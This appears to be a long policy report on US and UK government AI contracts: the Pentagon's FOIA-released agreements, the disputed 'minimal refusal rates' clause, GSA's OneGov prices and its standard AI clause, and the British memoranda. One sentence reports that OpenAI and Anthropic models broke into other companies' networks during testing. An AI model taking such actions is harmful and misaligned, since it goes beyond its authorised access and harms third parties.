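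The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency might not need their own contracts, because both are part of the Pentagon. OpenAI says its deal excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, but no similar exclusion is known for Google or xAI. Google's reported wording covers any lawful "government" purpose, not only military ones, so NSA analysts could be using Gemini under the April amendment. The CIA is outside the Pentagon and would more likely need its own agreement or an intermediary.

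### How the companies compare

The table covers only use on classified networks. "Published" means that a company or agency released the information under its own name, and "leaked" means that unnamed people supplied it. "Court" means court papers, and "FOIA" means records released under the Freedom of Information Act. Anthropic's column covers Claude as supplied through Palantir, and "other five" means Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection.

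| Part | OpenAI | Google | xAI (SpaceX) | Anthropic | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties and dates | Published | Parties published, signing date leaked | Parties published, approximate date leaked | Parties and start published | Parties published, dates unknown |
| Ceiling and obligated amount | Published for the 2025 agreement that the deal amends | Ceiling published, if the deal amends the 2025 award | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
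| Work statement | FOIA, in part | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | One phrase published |
| Usage restrictions | Published, in part | Leaked, in part | "All lawful use" leaked, any limits unknown | Court, in paraphrase | "Lawful operational use" published, any limits unknown |
| Model-access terms | Published, in summary | API access published, duty to adjust filters leaked | Network levels published, rest unknown | Court, in paraphrase | Network levels published, rest unknown |
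| Company staff inside the agency | FOIA, in part | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Oversight and audit rights | FOIA, section title only | Lack of a veto leaked, rest unknown | Unknown | Court (company cannot see use) | Unknown |
| Data rights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Termination | Published, in summary | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Modifications | Published and FOIA, in part | Existence of the April amendment published | Unknown | Court (proposed changes only) | Unknown |

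## What do the Pentagon contracts released under the Freedom of Information Act show?

Most of what the public knows about the work under the Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements comes from one FOIA lawsuit. It revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had agreed to advise the armed forces as well as build prototypes for them, and that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models that would rarely refuse a request. OpenAI says it rejected that wording. A Justice Department lawyer has promised the correct text, but the government had apparently not released it by early December 2026.

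### The lawsuit and the release

The Intercept brought the case with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that uses the courts mainly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. Both organizations have opposed OpenAI on other matters. LASST helped organize a coalition against the company's original restructuring plan, and The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 for training ChatGPT on copyrighted articles. This history is a reason to read the contract language separately from the commentary around it, but not to doubt the language itself.

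The request covered only final, signed contract documents. The Pentagon produced more than 400 pages, which The Intercept links to on LASST's website. The pages include paperwork from the original agreements with the four companies and from later amendments. The Intercept dates all four agreements to July 2025, although the database record for OpenAI's gives a start date of 16 June.

The Pentagon blacked out large parts of the documents. It cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it removed the descriptions of work added after the original signing. A company can consent to the release of its own confidential information, but not of information the government keeps secret. The Intercept's articles do not give the reason for each redaction, so it is unclear how much of the missing text could be released with the companies' consent.

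The four agreements seem to follow a single template. The Intercept found identical wording in several places across all four, and the known sums match. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to Google under agreement HQ0883-25-9-0013, according to the award notice reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the same figure for Anthropic, and OpenAI's award also began at that amount. If Pentagon staff wrote the shared clauses, the companies would have a weak claim that they are the companies' confidential information.

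### What the companies and the Pentagon agreed to exchange

When CDAO announced the awards, it presented them as a way to speed up the Pentagon's use of advanced AI. The contracts also commit the companies to a good deal of talking and teaching. According to The Intercept, all four agreed to provide:

- access to their best large language models
- feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI
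- briefings on how their models perform, on current and likely future applications, and on how the technology will develop
- tabletop exercises, in which their engineers and policy experts work through simulated scenarios with Pentagon staff
- forecasts of the risks that their next models or features might bring

Google also agreed to lead several seminars on "responsible AI" and brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries". The companies could give briefings in both classified and unclassified settings.

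An "information sharing" provision in all four agreements also allows the Pentagon to give the companies sensitive information: datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its "plans and strategies for future AI adoption". The companies can use what they learn to develop their technology. The parties hoped this would lead to repeated refinement of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

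Some of this was already public. When OpenAI launched its government programme in June 2025, it advertised custom models for national security and an early look at what was coming next. But readers of that announcement could not have known that the contract would require OpenAI to brief the Pentagon on future models, or that the Pentagon would share its own plans in return.

The Pentagon has sensible reasons to want these briefings. A military planner choosing a system for use in two years needs some idea of what models will be able to do by then, and the developers know more about that than anyone else. According to the contracts, the risk forecasts are meant to avoid "strategic surprise". Briefings and exercises are also cheap by defence standards, which may help explain why the Pentagon could start with only about $2 million per company.

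The arrangement also creates a commercial conflict of interest. The companies advise the Pentagon on how to adopt frontier AI, the product they sell, and they may see the Pentagon's future plans before other bidders do. Ordinary procurement rules often prevent a contractor that helps write an agency's requirements from competing to meet them. Those rules do not govern other transaction agreements, so any protection would have to be in the agreements themselves. The Intercept's articles mention no such protection. The risk is greater because a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a new competition.

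### How researchers and the companies responded

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together. In her reading, company engineers are "working in lockstep" with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing".

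The first half of that seems right, but the second half goes further than the contract language The Intercept quotes, which refers to warfighting, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems without describing a targeting tool. The redacted deliverables might include one. As evidence from outside the contracts, The Intercept cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

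Goodfriend also thinks the contracts cast doubt on the companies' red lines, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work on "autonomous systems" before they announced firm limits on autonomous weapons. The agreements and the limits may be consistent, since an autonomous system can be an unarmed drone or a program that sorts intelligence reports, and Anthropic's ban was on lethal autonomous warfare. But the same engineering could help an armed drone choose its targets, and the readable text does not show which uses the parties ruled out.

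Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected mainly to the risk forecasts. The contracts describe the companies as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Khlaaf called this claim dubious because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. She said the companies' published forecasts contained little evidence and favoured risks that suited their interests, such as an AI arms race. She wanted independent assessments instead, because a company reporting on the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest.

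Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, but the Pentagon would lose useful information if it stopped asking the companies, because outside experts cannot easily assess a model before its release. Whether anyone checks the forecasts matters more, and The Intercept's account does not mention any independent review.

Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment or answer questions about their contracts. OpenAI replied that its tools support legitimate national security work, including cyber defence, and refuse uses that cross its published red lines. In the statement that The Intercept quoted, OpenAI did not address the information-sharing terms.

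The Intercept's articles also quote no usage restriction from any of the four agreements as first signed. This gap matters because OpenAI had assured the public in June 2025 that all uses must comply with its usage policies. Breaking Defense (2025) noted at the time that those policies prohibited using its products to develop or use weapons. OpenAI's agreement may have incorporated the policies, or the company may have been describing its own expectation. Vivian Dong of LASST said the public deserved to know "how and under what constraints" the Pentagon was using the technology, but the reported contents of the release reveal far more about how it was used than about the constraints.

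### Work added after the original signing

According to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. Some of the redacted deliverables that the Pentagon added later could therefore be closer to real operations than the briefings and exercises in the unredacted text.

Spending records do not show what the added work cost. On 31 March 2026, a month after OpenAI's classified deal, HigherGov listed the potential value of the company's agreement as just one dollar more than at the start.

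### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested document, labelled P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement. Its list of deliverables includes "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". According to the text that The Intercept published, these are OpenAI models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal ...". The readable text does not describe the problem sets or the kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

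The parties disagree about whether this is the text they signed. The dispute developed as follows:

1. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document in which OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003.
2. The Pentagon later released a P00003 text containing the refusal clause. It had been asked for final documents only, and it did not mark this one as a draft.
3. The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said that the document was the signed and executed version.
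4. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
5. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, suggested that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.
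6. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said that the document "was not the final version". The lawyer promised the correct one but had no "definitive timeline".

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said the document appears to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that OpenAI rejected the phrase and the Pentagon agreed to remove it before signing.

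Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss made a narrower denial, saying the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That could be true even if the parties had signed the clause on 6 February and replaced it on 27 February. The table shows which denials would be true in each case.

| Where the phrase appears in signed text | OpenAI's denial | The Pentagon's denial |
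|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | True | True |
| In P00003, but removed by the 27 February amendment | False | Could be true |
| In P00003 and still in force | False | False |

The signature document shows that the two sides signed something called P00003, but someone could have filed an earlier draft with it by mistake. However, Pentagon staff selected the text and cleared it for release, and the government's lawyer then vouched for it. The Intercept also refers to two documents in which the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. The Pentagon and OpenAI call both of them drafts, which would mean that the Pentagon released the wrong text twice.

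OpenAI's account is still the most likely. Evans made a specific claim that the signed contract could disprove, and made it while the lawsuit was still producing documents. That would have been reckless if the company knew it had signed the clause. OpenAI would also know which draft it had rejected, so it makes sense that nobody noticed the error until a reporter asked the company. But the Pentagon could have ended most of the doubt by releasing one corrected page, and its delay is hard to explain if the final version was easy to find.

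The Pentagon wanted the clause on either account, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed it. The request is also consistent with Hegseth's January memo against company limits on lawful military uses.

### What the refusal clause would have required

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, so it depends heavily on which requests the model is given. Suppose testers give a model 990 routine intelligence tasks and ten requests for help spying on Americans. A model that refuses only those ten has a refusal rate of one per cent. A model that complies with all ten but wrongly refuses ten routine tasks has the same rate. The clause as published gives no number for "minimal" and does not distinguish between the two kinds of refusal.

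Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals, which any military customer would want. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize drone strikes, a task that armed forces may lawfully carry out. Anthropic had also trained Claude Gov to refuse less.

The clause would have mattered most if OpenAI's safeguards had blocked a request that the Pentagon considered lawful. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety stack, but the deliverables included "minimal refusal rates", so the Pentagon could have argued that a model that blocked too much was not what it had ordered. OpenAI might have replied that the definition covers refusals by the model itself, not blocks by a separate filter.

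Khlaaf also argued that, whatever the final contract says, private companies should not decide which safeguards apply in warfare, because the state is responsible for those decisions. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic, but Khlaaf also worries about models with too few safeguards. A public rule on refusals would address both concerns better than a contract clause that only the two parties can read.

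### The amendment of 27 February

Three weeks after the disputed signing, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to the amendment that put the company's models on classified networks. If the Pentagon numbers its modifications consecutively, this amendment is P00004. It contains the same heading about testing and refining OpenAI Mission Models, but the Pentagon blacked out all the text under it.

The public therefore cannot tell how the current agreement defines a Mission Model. Both denials concern the phrase "minimal refusal rates", so neither rules out different wording with a similar effect, such as a numerical limit on refusals or a duty to fix them on request. If the new definition only leaves out the disputed phrase, the Pentagon could support OpenAI's account by releasing that sentence, and would struggle to explain why it must stay secret when what the Pentagon calls the draft is already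 public.

More of the passage on staff is readable. The OpenAI engineers who will help government employees use the system may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. This is less unusual than it sounds, because defence contractors often send technicians to help with complicated equipment. But OpenAI had said its deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified AI, and it counts its staff with security clearances among the safeguards. In the text The Intercept quotes, the engineers' job is to make the system work for its users. An engineer might notice misuse, but might also be reluctant to obstruct the people they were sent to help.

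The Pentagon redacted the entire "System Oversight" section. The title could refer to monitoring by OpenAI, supervision by the Pentagon or human control over the model's output, which would protect the public to very different degrees. A supplier without monitoring rights may know very little about how its model is used. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

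OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Until the Pentagon releases Google's and xAI's classified-network deals, outsiders cannot tell whether those deals also contain an oversight section.

### Documents still to come

In September, The Intercept was still waiting for several documents, including classified-network contracts and the final text of P00003. Google's classified-network contract would be especially useful because it would show whether the leaked account of a duty to adjust safety filters is accurate.

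The release may also be missing OpenAI's early March amendment on surveillance. The Intercept connects only one of the released documents to OpenAI's classified deployment, and that document is dated February, several days before Axios reported the new wording. OpenAI has published two sentences from the amendment. A signed copy would show whether the parties changed anything else, and whether they put in writing the exclusion of intelligence agencies that OpenAI has only described.

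## What is published about the discounted government-wide offers?

GSA has announced the exact prices agencies pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok under OneGov, how long each offer lasts and who may order. No list of the agencies that ordered appears to be public, and the announcements don't include what each company forbids agencies to do with its model. The standard AI clause that GSA wrote for its contracts has been public since autumn 2026, and it contains far more text than has been published for any of the classified-network deals.

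### How an agency orders

Agencies used to negotiate separately for the same software and often paid different prices. GSA started OneGov in April 2025 to act as "one buyer" for all agencies, and made nearly two dozen deals in about nine months, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. As with other offers on the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA negotiates the price and terms once, and each agency places its own order. The agency then decides what to use the product for, and the company helps with setup and training.

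GSA announced the early AI offers as agreements with the developers, but the seller was usually Carahsoft, a reseller. Carahsoft's schedule contract covers products from more than 300 companies, and GSA had added ChatGPT to it in June 2024. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that the $1 ChatGPT offer was legally a contract modification that changed Carahsoft's price list. A FOIA request for GSA's "contract with OpenAI" might therefore return nothing. A better request would cite Carahsoft's contract, 47QSWA18D008F, and modification PS-1153, both identified in the GAO decision.

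Felipe Millon, OpenAI's head of government sales, told FedScoop that most of the company's OneGov contracts still involved a reseller. The Department of Health and Human Services, the first agency to take the $1 offer, bought through Carahsoft, although OpenAI trained the staff itself. In November 2025 Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first AI platform to sign directly with GSA.

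This division of labour makes it unclear who enforces the terms. Mike Horton, acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation until November 2025, worried that an agency would struggle to hold a company to a contract GSA wrote. Lawrence Hale of GSA replied that GSA negotiates prices, terms and accountability in advance and leaves daily support to the companies. Neither explained who would act if, for example, a company weakened a model's safety settings without telling its customers.

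### Price lists, announcements and reseller pages

The table compares the original offers with the terms on GSA's price list in late November 2026. Companies measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Product | Original offer | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency for one year | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per agency for up to one year | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
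| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency for one year | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

At these "per agency" prices, a department paid the same amount however many staff it had. GSA's original announcement gave the price of the Claude offer as $1 per agency, but *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gave it as $1 per user, which would come to $50,000 for a department with 50,000 users. GSA may have changed the unit when it extended the offer, or Will's report may be wrong.

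GSA disclosed more about the products than the Pentagon did in its award notices. The Claude offer was open to all three branches of government and included Claude for Government, a version approved for sensitive unclassified work, along with access to new models as Anthropic released them. In its Grok announcement, GSA named two models, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, and said xAI engineers would help agencies install them. Agencies could also move to other Grok subscriptions with stronger security approvals and higher usage limits, but GSA did not give a price for those.

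Neither announcement mentioned any restriction on use. The companies' ordinary usage policies may well have applied, since commercial purchases usually start from the seller's terms. GSA did not confirm this or say whether it had negotiated exceptions for law enforcement, immigration or other sensitive work.

Carahsoft's web pages gave more detail about what would happen when the offers ended. Google's customers "must renew at a per user price", according to one page quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically, and its price would depend on the number of users. For Claude, the page gave only the date access would end. Millon had told FedScoop earlier in the year that OpenAI could give agencies quotes for later years, but he would not share estimates with the reporter because the market was so competitive, so taxpayers could not find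 out what agencies might have to pay.

The public has only totals for orders. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. She did not break the orders down by agency or product. Spending records may not show them individually, because agencies generally do not have to report very small purchases, such as a one-dollar order, to the federal contract database. The annual use-case inventories do not record orders either.

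### The Ask Sage protest

Ask Sage, a small company that sells generative AI to agencies, tried to overturn the offers. On 15 August 2025 it filed protests against the ChatGPT and Claude deals with GAO, which hears complaints that an agency has broken procurement rules. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the main arguments, which came from Ask Sage's filings and its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force:

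- **Price.** The government must pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on a catalogue or the market, and $1 was neither.
- **Later costs.** GSA had signed one-year deals with "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five".
- **Security.** ChatGPT Enterprise had no authorization from FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services.
- **Competition.** Agencies would come to depend on the nearly free products, and rivals would be shut out.
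- **OneGov's own aims.** GSA had promised to deal directly with software makers but had gone through a reseller.

Ask Sage filed a third protest on much the same grounds after GSA announced the Gemini offer, as Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported.

The company had a commercial interest, since it was selling a competing product through the same Carahsoft contract. Its security argument was also only partly right. Chaillan said that the offers covered only commercial versions without federal approval, but GSA's announcement included Claude for Government, which already supported work at FedRAMP's High level. The complaint was more accurate about ChatGPT Enterprise, which did not receive even a Low authorization until about early 2026. His question about later years was a good one, and GSA had not answered it publicly when the offers began.

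GAO dismissed the protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on 18 December 2025, in nearly identical decisions, without ruling on these arguments. It held that a change to an existing contract is normally a matter of contract administration, which it does not review. It makes an exception if the change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only for protests by an actual or potential bidder for that contract. GAO treated Ask Sage as a supplier to Carahsoft, so Ask Sage did not qualify.

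On that reasoning, companies that sell through Carahsoft cannot challenge its price list at GAO, even though they may lose the most when a competitor's product drops to $1. Chaillan accused the government of using "exploitative loopholes" to avoid competition, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). GSA won without having to explain publicly how it judged the prices. The protest still added to public disclosure, because GAO's decisions are the clearest official account of how the offers work.

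### Savings, lock-in and the first renewals

GSA argues that through OneGov the government can get better terms as a single large buyer than as dozens of small ones. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's contracting arm, said that fragmented buying weakens the government's position and leaves agencies with different terms for the same product. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, called using OneGov for cloud services a "no-brainer" for similar reasons. The low AI prices also let agencies try the tools before committing to a long procurement.

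In September 2026 GSA put the savings from OneGov at about $1.68 billion. It attributed $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements that had given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, or about $400 per employee. GSA's announcement did not explain the calculation. If GSA compared the offers with list prices for everyone who had access, the savings include many licences that agencies would never have bought at full price. The 3.5 million figure counts employees with access, so it doesn't show how many use the tools or whether the tools save them time.

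In a March 2026 paper, Jessica Tillipman argued that a nominal price makes a deal look exciting and low-risk, while "the true economics" appear only after an agency has built the product into its daily work. In her view, leaving is hard mainly because it would disrupt the saved projects, habits and routines employees have built around the product, and not necessarily because the technology itself traps the agency. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, urging them to secure good terms while the promotional prices lasted. She also noted that the Federal Acquisition Regulation warns against below-cost opening prices for this reason.

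Horton made a cruder version of the same argument, saying the price might go from $1 a year to "a million dollars a minute". Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, was less worried. She told FedScoop that an agency would have to pay for integration and maintenance even with full-price licences, so these costs were not really hidden.

The renewals were the first test of these predictions. Anthropic's original offer was due to end on 10 August 2026, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*. The deadline later moved to 30 September and then to 31 October. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA announced a new agreement on 27 October, with a 40 per cent discount on tokens and no minimum purchase. GSA signed it even though President Trump had ordered agencies in February to stop using Claude; a court had blocked that order.

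Google extended its Gemini offer at the original price in September and again in November, this time until 28 February 2027. The offer also takes 20 per cent off the list price of Google's own cloud services. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that the public learned of the second extension from a change to GSA's website, and that Google declined to comment. xAI has not needed to renew because its offer was for 18 months from the start. As of late November, GSA's price list showed no terms for Grok after March 2027.

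So far Tillipman looks partly right. Agencies that use ChatGPT and Claude have gone from a nominal fee to paying for everything they use. But discounts of 40 and 50 per cent, with no minimum purchase, suggest that GSA still had some leverage. It probably helped that four companies offered fairly similar products and that two of them still charged less than a dollar.

A percentage discount is also less informative to the public than a price. The bill depends on how many tokens employees use, which is hard to predict. Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner, which has criticized vendors for being unclear about how they count and bill tokens. Wilkinson also cites a Forrester analyst who warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. The announcements also do not specify whether the discount applies to today's list price or to whatever the company charges later. If a company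 doubled its list price, an agency with a 50 per cent discount could pay today's full price.

Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he expected vendors to justify their renewal prices with usage and cost data. He said the pricing would be "transparent to us", meaning the government. No such data from the renewals appears to have been published.

### The standard AI clause

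GSA began writing a standard clause for AI contracts around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. On 6 March 2026 it published a nine-page draft for comment, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), numbered 552.239-7001.

The draft gave the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also barred the system from refusing to produce output because of the company's "discretionary policies", which would have included its usage policy. These terms would have extended the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" demand to civilian agencies.

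GSA added that companies would not have to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A model could therefore have kept the refusals it learned in training, but separate filters that enforce a company's policy would have been much harder to justify. The draft would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including those the government had already accepted, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

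Other parts of the draft would protect the government and, to some extent, the public. Companies could not train models on government data, and they would have to report within seven days any change that materially weakened their safety guardrails. Agencies would own whatever the system produced for them.

Contractors objected strongly. In its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, the Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association, asked whether "discretionary policies" included the safeguards that stop a model from explaining how to build weapons or encouraging self-harm. If so, it said, agencies might be unable to buy any safe commercial model. It asked GSA to exempt legal, security and essential safety safeguards. It also argued that a ban on foreign components would exclude almost every modern AI product, because developers everywhere use open-source software.

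GSA's revised draft of 17 June dropped the most disputed terms, the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, and only features that the company sold commercially. Under such a licence, an agency that had ordered a chatbot for drafting letters could not assume that it could also use it for surveillance.

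GSA received more than 75 further comments over the summer. Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule. At the end of September GSA issued the final text as a "class deviation", which let it change its contract rules at once and complete the formal rulemaking later. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it earlier. She describes the changes since June but does not mention any return of the "any lawful" licence or the ban on refusals. The table shows how some other terms changed.

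| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI that a contractor supplies or uses on a schedule contract | Any GSA contract in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Contracts under which the government is buying AI |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles" | A duty to "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
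| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Companies must "maximize" use of American models | Some exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Suspension | Until the company fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |

Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable. Tillipman said "Hallelujah" about the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The text's new definition of protected information about how the government uses AI closely resembles one she had proposed at a public session in July. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the clause a "significant improvement" but thought officials might still use the wording on objectivity to put political pressure on a vendor. Corynne McSherry of EFF objected that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological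 content", a phrase she did not think contractors or the public could understand.

The clause is an example of what disclosure can achieve before anyone signs. Lawyers, companies and civil liberties groups could read the "any lawful" licence and explain its problems, and GSA removed it within about three months. Anthropic had to oppose similar wording at the Pentagon in private negotiations, and the public learned of most of that dispute only after the negotiations had failed.

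### Terms the clause leaves out

GSA's published standard clause shows the baseline terms for every supplier, so nobody has to file a separate FOIA request for each company to learn them. The clause overrides conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

But the clause cannot show what is particular to each company. To know the full terms of one agency's access to Claude or Gemini, a reader would also need:

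- the company's usage policy as it stood when the agency ordered, with any negotiated exceptions
- the models and safety settings that the agency receives
- the price and its basis, including how the company counts tokens
- the order itself, with its purpose and scope of work
- any changes to the clause that a contracting officer approved
- the documents and test results that the company gave the government

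The order matters especially if the final clause still limits the licence to each order's scope, as the June draft did. A broadly worded order could then permit almost as much as the licence GSA dropped, and agencies do not routinely publish their orders.

The company's documents may also be hard to get. In the March draft, GSA promised not to disclose confidential documentation unless the law required it. FOIA is such a law, but the promise would help a company argue under Exemption 4 that it had supplied the information in confidence. The June draft went further and exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If a company withheld documents under that exemption, GSA would have no copies to release.

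It may also be difficult to tell which contracts contain the clause. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, but contracting officers decide whether to add it to other existing contracts.

### OpenAI's agreement of September 2026

OpenAI's new OneGov agreement was the first to replace a nominal fee with metered prices. It runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 and halves the price of tokens for ChatGPT models, with no access fee or minimum order. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026).

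State, local and tribal governments can also use the offer, which OpenAI estimates could reach about 23 million people. These governments can buy directly from OpenAI, from a reseller or through a cloud marketplace. Each route may involve a different contract, so a city that buys through a cloud marketplace may not have the same terms as a federal agency that orders from the schedule.

The only mention of legal terms in GSA's announcement is that the agreement incorporates "GSA's AI terms and conditions" to help protect government data. GSA did not quote those terms, but they are almost certainly some version of clause 552.239-7001. The trade association used a similar name for the clause in its comments on the March draft, and Anex-Ries called the final clause "GSA's final AI terms and conditions".

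Readers can therefore probably see the terms, but they cannot be sure which version applies. GSA announced the deal on 10 September, when the newest public text was the June draft, and issued the final clause about two and a half weeks later, just before the offer began. OpenAI may have accepted the June draft, the final text or a version negotiated for this deal. The June draft would require OpenAI to "ensure" that its models met the government's neutrality principles, while the final text requires only reasonable efforts. GSA could show which version applies by publishing the contract modification that put the offer on the schedule.

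## What do memoranda and model-testing agreements disclose?

The British government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these documents commit the signatories to very little. Agreements that let government testers examine a model before release have more practical effect, but neither the US nor the British government appears to have published the full text of any such agreement.

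### Four British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, negotiated all four memoranda in 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) was signed on 13 February. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), with a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, followed in June. DSIT published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) in July and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. All four provide for work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the part of DSIT that tests advanced models.

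| Company | Use in government | Work on AI security | Most definite promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Explore tools that help people find government information and services online | Continue existing research with AISI | To continue that research |
| Cohere | Explore tools for administration, data analysis and defence | Possible research with AISI | To give researchers on two government fellowship schemes its latest models |
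| OpenAI | Identify uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and security | Possible new programme for sharing technical information with AISI | To help DSIT identify ways to build AI infrastructure |
| Google DeepMind | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and a Gemini version based on England's national curriculum | Joint research with AISI | To give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models |

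Most of the wording is cautious. The parties will "explore" an idea, or their work "may include" it, so they could do almost nothing and still be consistent with the text. Cohere's promise to the fellows and Google DeepMind's promise to AISI are more specific, so an outsider could ask whether the companies had kept them. But "priority" is undefined, so AISI might get a model weeks before the public does, or only before other outside researchers.

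The defence section of Cohere's memorandum is short, but it mentions "informing the development of policy positions". As with the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, a company would advise on policy for a market where it hopes to sell. Readers can see this risk only because DSIT published the text.

### What "not legally binding" means

Each memorandum describes itself as voluntary and not legally binding. If Google DeepMind gave AISI no models, ministers could complain or end the partnership, but they could not sue for breach. The government also does not have to buy anything. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* pointed out that the government can still choose Claude if Anthropic offers a good deal.

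The memoranda are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which means they do not change any contract between the same parties. To learn what a company must do, a reader therefore has to find the contract, if there is one.

The Google DeepMind memorandum has the most detailed terms of this kind. It lasts 36 months, creates no financial commitments and gives Google neither an advantage nor a disadvantage when it competes for future government work. It also states that neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in a later purchase. A company could not enforce these assurances through the memorandum, but procurement law already requires departments to treat bidders fairly.

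### Purchases and data arrangements the memoranda leave out

When DSIT signed its memorandum with OpenAI, the government was already using the company's GPT-4o model in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to policy consultations. The department mentioned this use in its press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. The memorandum does not mention it, nor does it disclose what the government paid or what happened to the responses.

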